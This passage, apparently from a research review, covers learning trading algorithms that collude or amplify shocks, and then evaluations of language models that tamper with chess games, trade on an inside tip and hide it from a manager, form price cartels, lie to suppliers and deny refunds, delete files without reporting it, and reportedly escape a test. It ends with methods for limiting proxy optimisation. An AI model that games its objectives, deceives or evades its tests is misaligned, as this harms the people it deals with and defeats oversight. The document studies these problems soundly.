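4. A market maker sees the total of all these orders and sets a price, using patterns in the last 10,000 periods to limit both its pricing errors and the amount it has to hold.
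5. Another group of investors buys less when the price is high and more when it is low. They ignore what the price might reveal about the asset's value.
6. Each learning trader receives its own profit and updates its estimates.

The update for an order x in situation s is

Q(s, x) → (1 − α)Q(s, x) + α[profit + ρ max Q(s′, x′)].

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the orders x′ available in it, and ρ is the discount, set at 0.95. The forgetting rate α, usually 0.01, is the weight on the latest result. The situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. At first the traders choose orders at random, then they gradually shift to those with the highest estimates.

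Dou and colleagues measured the results with an index that is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they match a cartel's. When noise was low and many investors ignored information, the index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. At an index of 0.75 in the two-trader example, each trader would earn 17.5 by ordering 3.5.

### Punishment when prices are informative

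In these quiet markets, the traders had learned to punish aggressive trading. When the researchers forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a single period, it earned more at first. In the next period both traded aggressively, which left both worse off, and they reacted more weakly in the period after that. On average, the traders did not respond to small price disturbances but responded to medium and large ones to a similar degree, which is how a strategy with a trigger point would behave.

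In another test, Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the traders. The index fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the extra profit depended on reacting to past prices.

The traders reached this arrangement without any representation of a rival or a threat. Dou and colleagues explain it roughly as follows:

1. While both traders choose at random, large orders earn more on average, so both come to prefer them.
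2. As random choices become rarer, both trade heavily. Prices move a long way, and both traders' estimates for the periods after a large price move become low.
3. After a modest price move, a large order leads to one of those poor periods. Its estimated value falls until a small order looks better.
4. Once both switch to small orders, their profits rise, which reinforces the switch. A large order is still the learned response to a large price move, so it now works as a punishment.

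This requires many investors who ignore information. When there are few, the market maker pays more attention to what orders reveal about the asset's value, so informed traders have to keep their orders small relative to the noise to avoid giving away what they know. Prices then reveal little about any one trader's orders, and traders can't reliably tell when to punish one another.

### A shared learning bias when prices are noisy

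With a lot of noise, or few of those investors, the traders still earned more than the competitive profit, but they didn't punish each other for trading more aggressively. When the researchers forced one trader to do so, its profit rose and its rival didn't react. In the next period, the first trader went back to its old, less profitable order.

The reason is a flaw in how the traders learn from bad luck. In the earlier example, suppose noise traders buy 10 shares and push the price up by another 10. A trader who ordered 4 shares then pays 40 more, while one who ordered 3 pays 30 more, so larger orders have more variable results. After a very bad result, a trader gives the large order a low estimate and stops choosing it, so the estimate stays low. After a very good result, the trader keeps choosing the order until more typical results bring the estimate down. Dou and colleagues call this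 over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

The bias is nearly the opposite of the selection effect in backtests, which produces overestimates. A Q-learning trader keeps testing the actions it picks, so it corrects overestimates but not underestimates.

Slower forgetting reduces the bias because a single result counts for less. In the noisy market, the index was 0.8 to 0.9 with the fastest forgetting tested and 0.1 to 0.2 with the slowest. Better learning therefore lowered both traders' profits. When Dou and colleagues let the traders learn their own forgetting rates, the traders could settle on poor rates, even though either could have gained by learning more accurately if the other didn't.

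### Who pays

In the low-noise market with many investors who ignore information, each of the two traders earned about 54 per period, and those investors lost the combined 108. In the high-noise market, the traders again earned about 54 each, but the investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both markets.

Collusion also made prices less informative, because traders held back their orders and the price reflected less of what they knew. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders. In the two-trader example, this measure falls by 23% when each trader orders 3.5 instead of 4, and the price rises by 7 points instead of 8, when it should rise by 12. In the simulations, liquidity (the market's ability to absorb a random order) also fell, and prices were further from the asset's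 value. These results weaken the argument that profit-seeking makes prices accurate. Adding more learning traders improved all three measures.

### Is it really collusion?

Dou and colleagues count an outcome as collusive if profits exceed the competitive level and each trader could gain in the short run by departing from it at the others' expense. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that this definition is too broad, because a cartel exists only if somebody punishes cheating. They test for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one trader to cheat in the copy, and comparing how its rival behaves in the two versions.

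With an ordinary level of noise, Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders limited their orders almost as much as a cartel would, scoring 0.86 on an index based on order sizes. Yet when one trader cheated, its rival never reacted, and the cheater gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. A trader trained only on current-period profit, which future punishment could not affect, limited its orders even more. The restraint disappeared when the traders also learned from what their other possible orders would have earned. This supports Dou and colleagues' over-pruning explanation, but suggests that "collusion" is a misleading name for the restraint.

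With low noise, the rival responded, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This is consistent with the finding of punishment in quiet markets, because Tran and Yu's market had no investors who ignore information, and Dou and colleagues also found no punishment when those investors were few. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to call the outcome in noisy markets. The other traders lose money either way, but if the cause is a learning error, more accurate learning might help, while making punishment harder would not.

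Tran and Yu also found that a habit can produce profits above the competitive level. They trained a small language model to trade against copies of itself, and it learned to order exactly the value stated in its instructions. In a noisy market, this earned about 15% more than competition, slightly more than a cartel would earn. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone. Tran and Yu's formula for fixed rules gives these orders a score of about −1.7 on their index in a market with half the noise, which is far more aggressive than competition.

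Models can earn the same profit while behaving differently. In a separate pricing game, Tran and Yu trained the same model against two kinds of rival. One always copied the model's last price, and the other kept undercutting it. Models trained in either way could charge high prices and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit when paired with copies of themselves, so a regulator looking only at prices and profits could not have told them apart. Those trained against the copying rival didn't respond when one of the pair cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

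### Do the results carry over to other learners?

Dou and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept, and its simulated traders are among the simplest learners available. These traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods before their strategies stopped changing for good. At one decision a second during US trading hours, 20 million periods would take over three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. A firm would therefore have to train such a system in simulation, and what the system learned would depend on how realistic the other simulated traders were.

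More advanced learners don't all behave the same way. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained neural-network traders in a market calibrated to realistic conditions. The traders behaved broadly like a fully informed, rational trader but fell short of it quantitatively. Tran and Yu cite work in which neural-network learners set prices closer to the competitive level than simple Q-learning does. They also cite other studies that attribute apparent punishment to the learning process itself.

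In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) found that learning bidders in a simulated electricity market also sometimes colluded without being instructed to, keeping outcomes above the competitive level. Electricity markets often have only a few large sellers who compete repeatedly, which makes coordination easier than in a share market with thousands of traders.

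The number of traders may matter less if many of them use the same software. In their main experiments, Dou and colleagues gave the traders identical algorithms, which helped both kinds of collusion, though neither kind required identical algorithms. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the same concern as Hall about similar models, because the argument that a market can make up for naive traders assumes that their errors are independent.

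### Hall's argument that a trader could learn to amplify shocks

Hall took the argument from collusion to financial stability. His 2024 speech imagines "Flo", a neural network that earns its profit by predicting other people's trades. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A neural network could learn to predict how other traders will behave, including when limits on their losses will force them to sell. High-frequency programs already predict orders over very short periods.
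2. Training rewards the network for profit and nothing else.
3. Sudden shifts in supply and demand offer some of the largest profits to a trader who can predict them.
4. The network's own orders can make such a shift larger or more likely.
5. Training will therefore favour orders that amplify a shock, if they are profitable enough.
6. This behaviour may stay hidden until a shock occurs.

An invented example shows how the last three steps could work. A shock has cut a share's price from $100 to $96, and a large fund must sell its holding if the price reaches $95. Flo borrows 100 shares and sells them at an average of $95.50, which pushes the price down to $95. The fund's forced sale then takes the price to $88. Flo buys 100 shares back at an average of $88.50, which lifts the price to $89, and makes a profit of $700. If the fund's limit had been $90, the fall to $95 would not have forced it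 to sell, and Flo would have bought back at the same average of $95.50 and lost its trading costs. A system that had learned to tell these two cases apart would leave the price alone on most days, and a test without a vulnerable fund would not reveal the strategy.

The spoofing and benchmark experiments, in which learning systems profited by changing prices or other traders' behaviour, support the fourth step. The fifth depends heavily on how the system is trained. In a backtest on recorded prices, the fund sells at the same moment whatever the system does, so the system can't learn to trigger the sale. It could learn this only in a simulation with traders who react, or in live trading. Severe shocks are also rare, so the system would have few real examples to learn from. A wrong guess about when the fund must sell could be costly.

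Hall acknowledges that human traders have the same incentive, and notes that regulators already deal with it through rules against market abuse. Byrd's 2022 paper reports that the US derivatives regulator filed and settled 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one for a record $920 million. Unlike a person, who has to decide to spoof, Byrd's AI trader learned to do it from a reward that its designer might have thought harmless. Laws that depend on intent are therefore harder to apply to such a system, and many copies of it could learn the same strategy at once.

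### Evidence from real markets

Hall cited a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, which found that firms trading with their own money commonly used machine learning, but mostly simple statistical models rather than neural networks. These models relied on features such as recent price trends and the balance of buy and sell orders. He also understood that some firms used deep learning to look for trading signals but acted on them through more predictable programs. Most firms in the survey thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future, and Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has since approved a Nasdaq order type based on it.

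Automated trading can amplify price falls in real markets. Hall points to flash crashes, in which high-frequency firms have set off self-reinforcing waves of selling. But programs with similar limits on losses could cause the same pattern without any of them having learned to profit from it.

The closest evidence on collusion in real markets comes from outside finance. Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition and raise prices. Petrol stations post their prices publicly, so each can see exactly what nearby rivals charge. Share traders usually can't see exactly what their rivals have done, which is why noise matters so much in the trading simulations.

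Collusion between trading systems would be hard to confirm. Tran and Yu's test requires a copy of the market in which one trader can be made to cheat, and nobody can copy a live exchange along with everyone trading on it. They suggest simulating the market or comparing cheating across similar markets, which would give less precise results. A regulator would also need access to the trading systems, because it couldn't tell from profits and prices alone whether traders were punishing one another, making the same learning error or following a fixed habit.

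## Language models told to win or to make money

A user can also give an AI system its objective in a sentence, such as "win this game" or "make as much profit as you can". Sun and colleagues trained Trade-R1 on trading returns, but a general-purpose language model has usually been trained for other things. Its developer trains it first to predict text, then to write answers that people or a reward model rate highly, and then, by reinforcement learning, to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Each stage has its own proxy, such as a rater's approval or a passed test.

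During the task, the numbers that training adjusted normally stay fixed. The model picks each action from the probabilities

π(action | instruction, events so far),

so the instruction is just part of the text on which those probabilities depend. When a Q-learning trader loses money on an order, it lowers its estimate for that order. When a language model loses money, the loss appears as another line of text. The model may reason about the loss and plan better, sometimes very well, but no procedure adjusts it until profit rises. Its response to "make a profit" depends on habits from training.

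In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods for less than they cost. A system that searched for the highest profit would have refused such deals, but training had probably rewarded Claude for pleasing the people it talked to.

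### Three explanations of bad conduct

A model that cheats at a game or lies to a supplier may have learned reward hacking in training. If training rewarded it for passing coding tests by faking a result, it may do something similar on a new task.

The model may instead be following its instruction literally. The user asked for a win and didn't mention the rules, so the model treats whatever the user hasn't forbidden as allowed.

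A language model told to make money may act ruthlessly because it is playing a part. Its training text includes many stories about ruthless traders, and an artificial scenario can resemble the start of one. The model may also treat the scenario as a game in which nobody gets hurt.

These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Habit from training | Literal reading | Role-play |
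| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the model before and after reinforcement learning | More cheating afterwards, especially on tasks like those in training | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Forbid the specific behaviour | Some cheating continues | Cheating stops | Depends on the part |
| Convince the model that the situation is real | Little change | Little change | Conduct changes |

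The causes can also combine. For example, reinforcement learning could make a model interpret its instructions more literally, so no single comparison can establish which cause is responsible.

### Cheating at chess

In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked language models to beat Stockfish at chess. The models had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play, but they had access to the computer that stored the game, and some tampered with it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, did this by default in a substantial fraction of trials. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. In the first results, from February 2025, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and R1 in 11%.

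GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't reason in this way, tried to cheat only after the researchers hinted that normal play would fail. If the user wants a win and normal play can't produce one, breaking the rules is the only way to comply, so a literal reading of the instruction explains their cheating fairly well. It explains less about o1-preview, which cheated without the hint. That model had been through more reinforcement learning, which might explain the difference, but it may also just have been better at finding the weakness.

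### Comparing models before and after training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving four pairs of open models eight tasks, each with an unintended way to score well. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning.

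In one task, the model records sales on the last day of a quarter. The valid sales don't reach its quota, but its emails include others that it shouldn't count, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. In another task, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong answer.

The second model in each pair cheated 32% to 170% more often than the first. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the rest, so a rate of 10% would become about 40% on coding tasks and 14% on others. Since many of the training problems involved code, this pattern supports the idea that the models learned the habit of cheating in training. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, though, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded actual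 cheating or had only taught a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely.

In research that Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct elsewhere, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

### What happens when the prompt forbids cheating

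Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told models not to use the specific trick available in each task. Cheating on the sales quota fell almost to zero, as expected if the models were taking their instructions literally. Cheating on the coding tasks fell much less, which fits better with a habit of cheating. The same model may therefore cheat for different reasons on different tasks.

When the prompt allowed a model to skip an impossible item in a data-entry task, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, which made up answers 7% of the time. A similar option helped less on the coding tasks.

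*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the effect of prompt wording on a larger scale, using 22 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three prompts. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary prompt and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed the banned behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to.

A model can also break a rule that it has understood. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where no prompt had encouraged it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. When the institute later asked models about their actions,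 they described them as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The newest models vary widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this rate, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to free up space in shared storage. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needs and finishes without reporting this.

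| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates show that heavy use of reinforcement learning, which all these developers rely on, doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. They aren't comparable with the 37% from chess, because these tasks differ and most of them presumably have an honest solution.

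### A trader with an inside tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known experiment on a model under pressure to make money. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. GPT-4's manager wrote that the firm needed better results, and GPT-4 searched for promising trades without success. A colleague then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares anyway in roughly three-quarters of runs. It then usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade. It used the tip less often when the researchers removed sources of pressure.

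Apollo reused the scenario in 2025 with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to test a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Llama also sometimes traded on the tip and hid that it had done so.

The concealment counts against a literal reading of the instruction, because a model that took "make money" as permission to use the tip would have no reason to hide it. Role-play is harder to rule out, because the emails resemble the plot of a film about a desperate trader, and such a character would lie to the boss. The model's better behaviour under less pressure doesn't distinguish between the explanations, since a character with less motive would also behave better.

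### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* is a much longer test from Andon Labs, the evaluation company that worked with Anthropic on the office shop. A model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for one year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The run ends early if the model fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

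Balances on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 held the record with $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.

The models made some of the money through misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* recounts that Opus 4.6, its successor Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. In the *arena* version, where several models run vending machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 got its rivals to agree on prices, and bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

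An arena game in July 2026 shows how much a model can gain by breaking a price agreement. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose customers want 90 bottles, buy from the cheapest machine, and split evenly between machines with equal prices. If all three models charge $2.15, each earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If one charges $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60.

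According to the Japanese news service TechFeed, Sol broke two agreements in these games and Claude Opus 5 broke 11. Opus 5 dropped a deal with a third model, Kimi K3, and did not say so for a week. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also made up supplier bids and ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares newer models. Since models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. For example, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

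| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct, alone or in the arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

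The prompt is easy to take literally, because every refund lowers the balance, the only number that counts. Yet GPT-6 Astra had the same prompt and earned the most of these five models without lying, so neither the wording nor the pursuit of a high balance made dishonesty necessary. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that training matters, but doesn't show which part of it. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but this is weak evidence that refusing to collude lowered its earnings. The balances come from games without rivals, and the margin of error on Opus 5's average is about $2,100, more than the gap between the two models.

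Better conduct doesn't always carry over to the next model. By May 2026, Opus 4.8 had dropped most of its predecessors' tricks, though it still did some price-fixing. Andon Labs thought it was avoiding penalties more than following ethical principles. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that a newer Claude model had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

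### Contests with real money

A backtest is a poor way to judge a language model's trading, because the model's training data may describe what happened next. Xia and colleagues reviewed 185 studies. Of the 80 that tested a complete trading system, only 50 reported separating their data properly by time. Live trading avoids this problem but produces evidence slowly.

In autumn 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about 17 days, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, while GPT-5 lost more than 60%. Over 17 days, luck alone moves an annualised Sharpe ratio by about √(365/17) = 4.6 either way. The best of six independent traders without skill would average a Sharpe ratio of about 5.9, or 1.27 times 4.6.

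The winner's 22% return is also no sign of skill. If an account's value typically moves by 5% a day, chance moves it by about 21% over 17 days, and the luckiest of six accounts would gain roughly 26% on average. It would take about four years to distinguish a trader with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 from one with no skill, at two standard errors, and developers would have replaced the model several times by then. Vending-Bench can simulate its year again, but a trading contest can't rerun the market. Running many copies of a model at once would average out the randomness in its choices, but all the copies would face the same market.

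Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026 it listed 15 businesses, all losing money, with 12 sales between them. Exhibit Volume had sold nothing and lost $18, while Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177. At this stage, a business's rank by profit depends mostly on how little it has spent.

### Artificial tests and models that recognise them

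Critics object that these scenarios are contrived. Palisade's models faced an opponent they couldn't beat, and Apollo's researchers put GPT-4 under several kinds of pressure just before the tip arrived. Such experiments show that a model can misbehave, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so at work. The sales and storage tasks partly answer this objection, because quotas and full disks are common in offices. Different models also behave very differently in the same scenario, so the scenario can't be the only cause of the misbehaviour.

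A harder problem is that models may recognise a test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details of the paper about it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts, paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and finished twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs thought caution only partly explained the low score.

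A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues mention an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was in a test, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases. But a model can also justify misconduct by reasoning that the customers aren't real. That may partly explain why Opus 5 behaved badly in the arena five days after Anthropic had reported that it deceived less than other recent Claude models.

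Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that misconduct isn't safe just because a model recognises that it is in a simulation. According to TechFeed's summary, he argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models reliably can. A July 2026 case supports him. InternetUA reports that a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

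## Methods for keeping optimisation close to the intended goal

Potential-based shaping, Trade-R1's check on reasoning and Byrd's spoofing detector deal with faults their designers had anticipated. Many of the failures in games and trading were unexpected, so designers also need methods that limit damage from faults nobody has thought of.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer usually imagines some situations, writes a reward, and keeps it if it produces good behaviour in them. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a system should treat the reward as evidence about the goal in those situations and stay uncertain about the goal elsewhere. They assume that the designer picks a stated reward with a probability proportional to

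exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the reward produces in training),

where β is higher for more careful designers. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the stated reward to the goals that could have led somebody to write it.

Suppose a designer is writing a reward for a program that trades shares in a simulator. A reward that subtracts trading costs leads to a policy that makes 6 before costs and 5 after. A reward that ignores costs leads to a policy that makes 8 before costs and 3 after. If β is 1, the designer subtracts costs with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 88%, when the owner cares about profit after costs, and with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁸), or 12%, when the owner cares only about profit before costs. A program that initially gives the two goals equal probability, and then receives a reward that subtracts costs, should assign an 88% probability to the owner caring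 about profit after costs.

Suppose the real market has options but the simulator had none. A penalty for selling crash insurance would not have changed behaviour in the simulator, so its absence from the reward is no evidence about whether the owner objects to such sales. The program has to rely on its prior. Suppose that prior gives an even chance that selling insurance does the owner 10 worth of harm on top of its effect on expected profit. The program can make 5 from shares alone, or 7 if it also sells insurance. The stated reward is higher for the second plan, but that plan could be worth either 7 or −3 to the owner, so a cautious program trades only shares.

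Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to cross a map to reach a target. The designer had planned for grass and dirt, but the map also contained lava, which the stated reward gave the robot no reason to avoid. A robot that followed the stated reward often drove through the lava, while one that considered many possible goals and planned for the worst of them did so much less often.

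The main weakness is that this caution applies to everything new, good or bad. If selling insurance would have done no harm, the program has given up a profit of 2. The program also has to detect that a situation is new. Lo's second imaginary fund reproduced the payoff from selling a put by trading ordinary shares, which the simulator did contain, so a program that checked only for unfamiliar assets would miss this. The method takes a lot of computation too, because the system has to work out how it would have behaved under many rewards that the designer didn't choose.

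### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, in *Quantilizers* (2016), kept the proxy but made the system optimise it less. A *quantiliser* chooses a plan in four steps:

1. Estimate how often each plan occurs in ordinary behaviour, for example from records of human traders.
2. Rank the plans by the proxy.
3. Keep the top-ranked plans that together make up a fraction q of ordinary behaviour.
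4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how common it is.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour, so the expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q, or 100 if q is 0.01. This limit holds even if the harm hasn't been specified, which makes it useful against faults that nobody has foreseen.

Suppose human traders use 1,000 plans equally often, and the plan with the highest recorded profit sells so much crash insurance that it will ruin the firm. A human trader picks this plan 0.1% of the time, while a system that maximises recorded profit always picks it. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the 100 plans with the highest recorded profit, so it picks the ruinous one 1% of the time. With q = 0.01, it chooses among the top ten and picks the ruinous one 10% of the time. Both probabilities reach the limit of 1/q times the human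 rate because the ruinous plan is among the top-scoring plans.

Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only that ordinary behaviour keeps expected harm below some level, no other method scores higher on the proxy than quantilisation while giving the same guarantee.

The best experimental evidence for quantilisation is fairly limited. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey built three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, one of them based on the game Video Pinball. Quantilisation did better than the methods he compared it with on all three. His analysis also shows that if the demonstrations are reasonably good and the proxy overestimates performance, quantilisation gives a better guarantee than either copying the demonstrations or maximising the proxy. If the proxy underestimates performance, one of those two extremes does.

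The guarantee depends heavily on how safe ordinary behaviour is. If ordinary behaviour leads to ruin once in a million days, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000 days. If ordinary behaviour leads to ruin once in 50 days, the upper limit on the quantiliser's daily chance of ruin is 200%, so the guarantee provides no protection.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a trader picks a new action from the best tenth every minute, and ten particular actions in a row would ruin it. Each action can become ten times as likely, so the sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Choosing one complete plan for the day would keep any plan at most ten times as likely, but the designer would need to know how common every plan is.

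### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

A more common way to restrain a learner is to let it optimise the proxy but subtract a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted policy. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan worked out how large this penalty needs to be. As in their definition of reward hacking, the proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, here the trusted one.

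The proxy can then be split into two parts. In units of standard deviations,

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error,

where the error has no correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. A learner can raise the proxy by raising either part. How much it can gain from the error depends on how far it moves from the reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure by χ² (chi-squared). To calculate χ², take the ratio of how often the new and old policies reach each situation and action, subtract 1, square the result, and average it over the old policy's behaviour. The error can rise by at most √χ², so

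gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

For a single choice, this formula also applies to quantilisation, with χ² equal to 1/q − 1. The table assumes r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores. The last column also assumes that the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal, as in the mildest form of Goodhart's law.

| Fraction q | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Gain if both are normal |
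| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

In the normal case, harder optimisation keeps helping. But a correlation of 0.8 is also compatible with a proxy that is badly wrong about a few rare plans. The guarantee has to cover that possibility, so it disappears somewhere between the best 20% and the best 10%. A designer who knows only the correlation can't tell which of the two columns is closer to the truth.

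Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise changes in the probability of each action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers should instead penalise changes in how often the system reaches each situation, because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a trusted policy buys or sells one share each minute with equal probability. Over a 390-minute trading day, its final holding is typically within about 20 shares of zero. A policy that buys 55% of the time behaves almost the same each minute, but ends the day with 39 shares on average. The trusted policy rarely holds that many, so its record provides little evidence about whether the proxy is reliable at that level.

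Researchers tested a penalty on situations against the usual penalty on actions in four realistic settings. Three were traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks like those Pan and colleagues had used to study faulty proxies, and the fourth was training a language model on human feedback. The penalty on situations prevented reward hacking better.

The designer still has to choose how strong to make the penalty, and the right strength depends on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. If r is 0.5 instead of 0.8, choosing from the best 20% no longer guarantees an improvement, and the worst case is a loss of 0.66. The trusted policy also has to be worth trusting. If a policy has sold crash insurance through ten calm years, profit will correlate closely with the owner's goal over that period, and a penalty for departing from the policy would keep a learner exposed to the same crash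 risk.

Finally, χ² is infinite if the new policy does anything the old one never did, so the formula gives no guarantee for new strategies. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and a similar penalty for departing from human play would probably have made it weaker.

### Caps and penalties

If the designer can name the risk, such as a large holding or a severe loss, they can cap it instead of penalising it. A system with a cap can make the same choices as one with a penalty on an ordinary day, but very different choices on other days.

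Suppose a market maker expects to gain e on each share it holds. With a penalty of 0.1h² for holding h shares, it maximises eh − 0.1h² by holding 5e shares. With a cap of 10 shares instead, it can hold at most 10 and there is no penalty.

| Expected gain per share | Holding with the penalty | Holding with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 |

When there is little to gain, the penalty makes the system hold less, while the cap lets it hold the full 10 shares for almost no benefit. When the expected gain is enormous, the system holds far more than 10 shares despite the penalty. If the opportunity is real, this is the better result, since the system makes 2,000 before the penalty, compared with 200 under the cap. But an enormous expected gain may also mean that the system has found a fault in its simulator or overestimated its best option. A cap limits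 the resulting loss even if nobody identifies the mistake.

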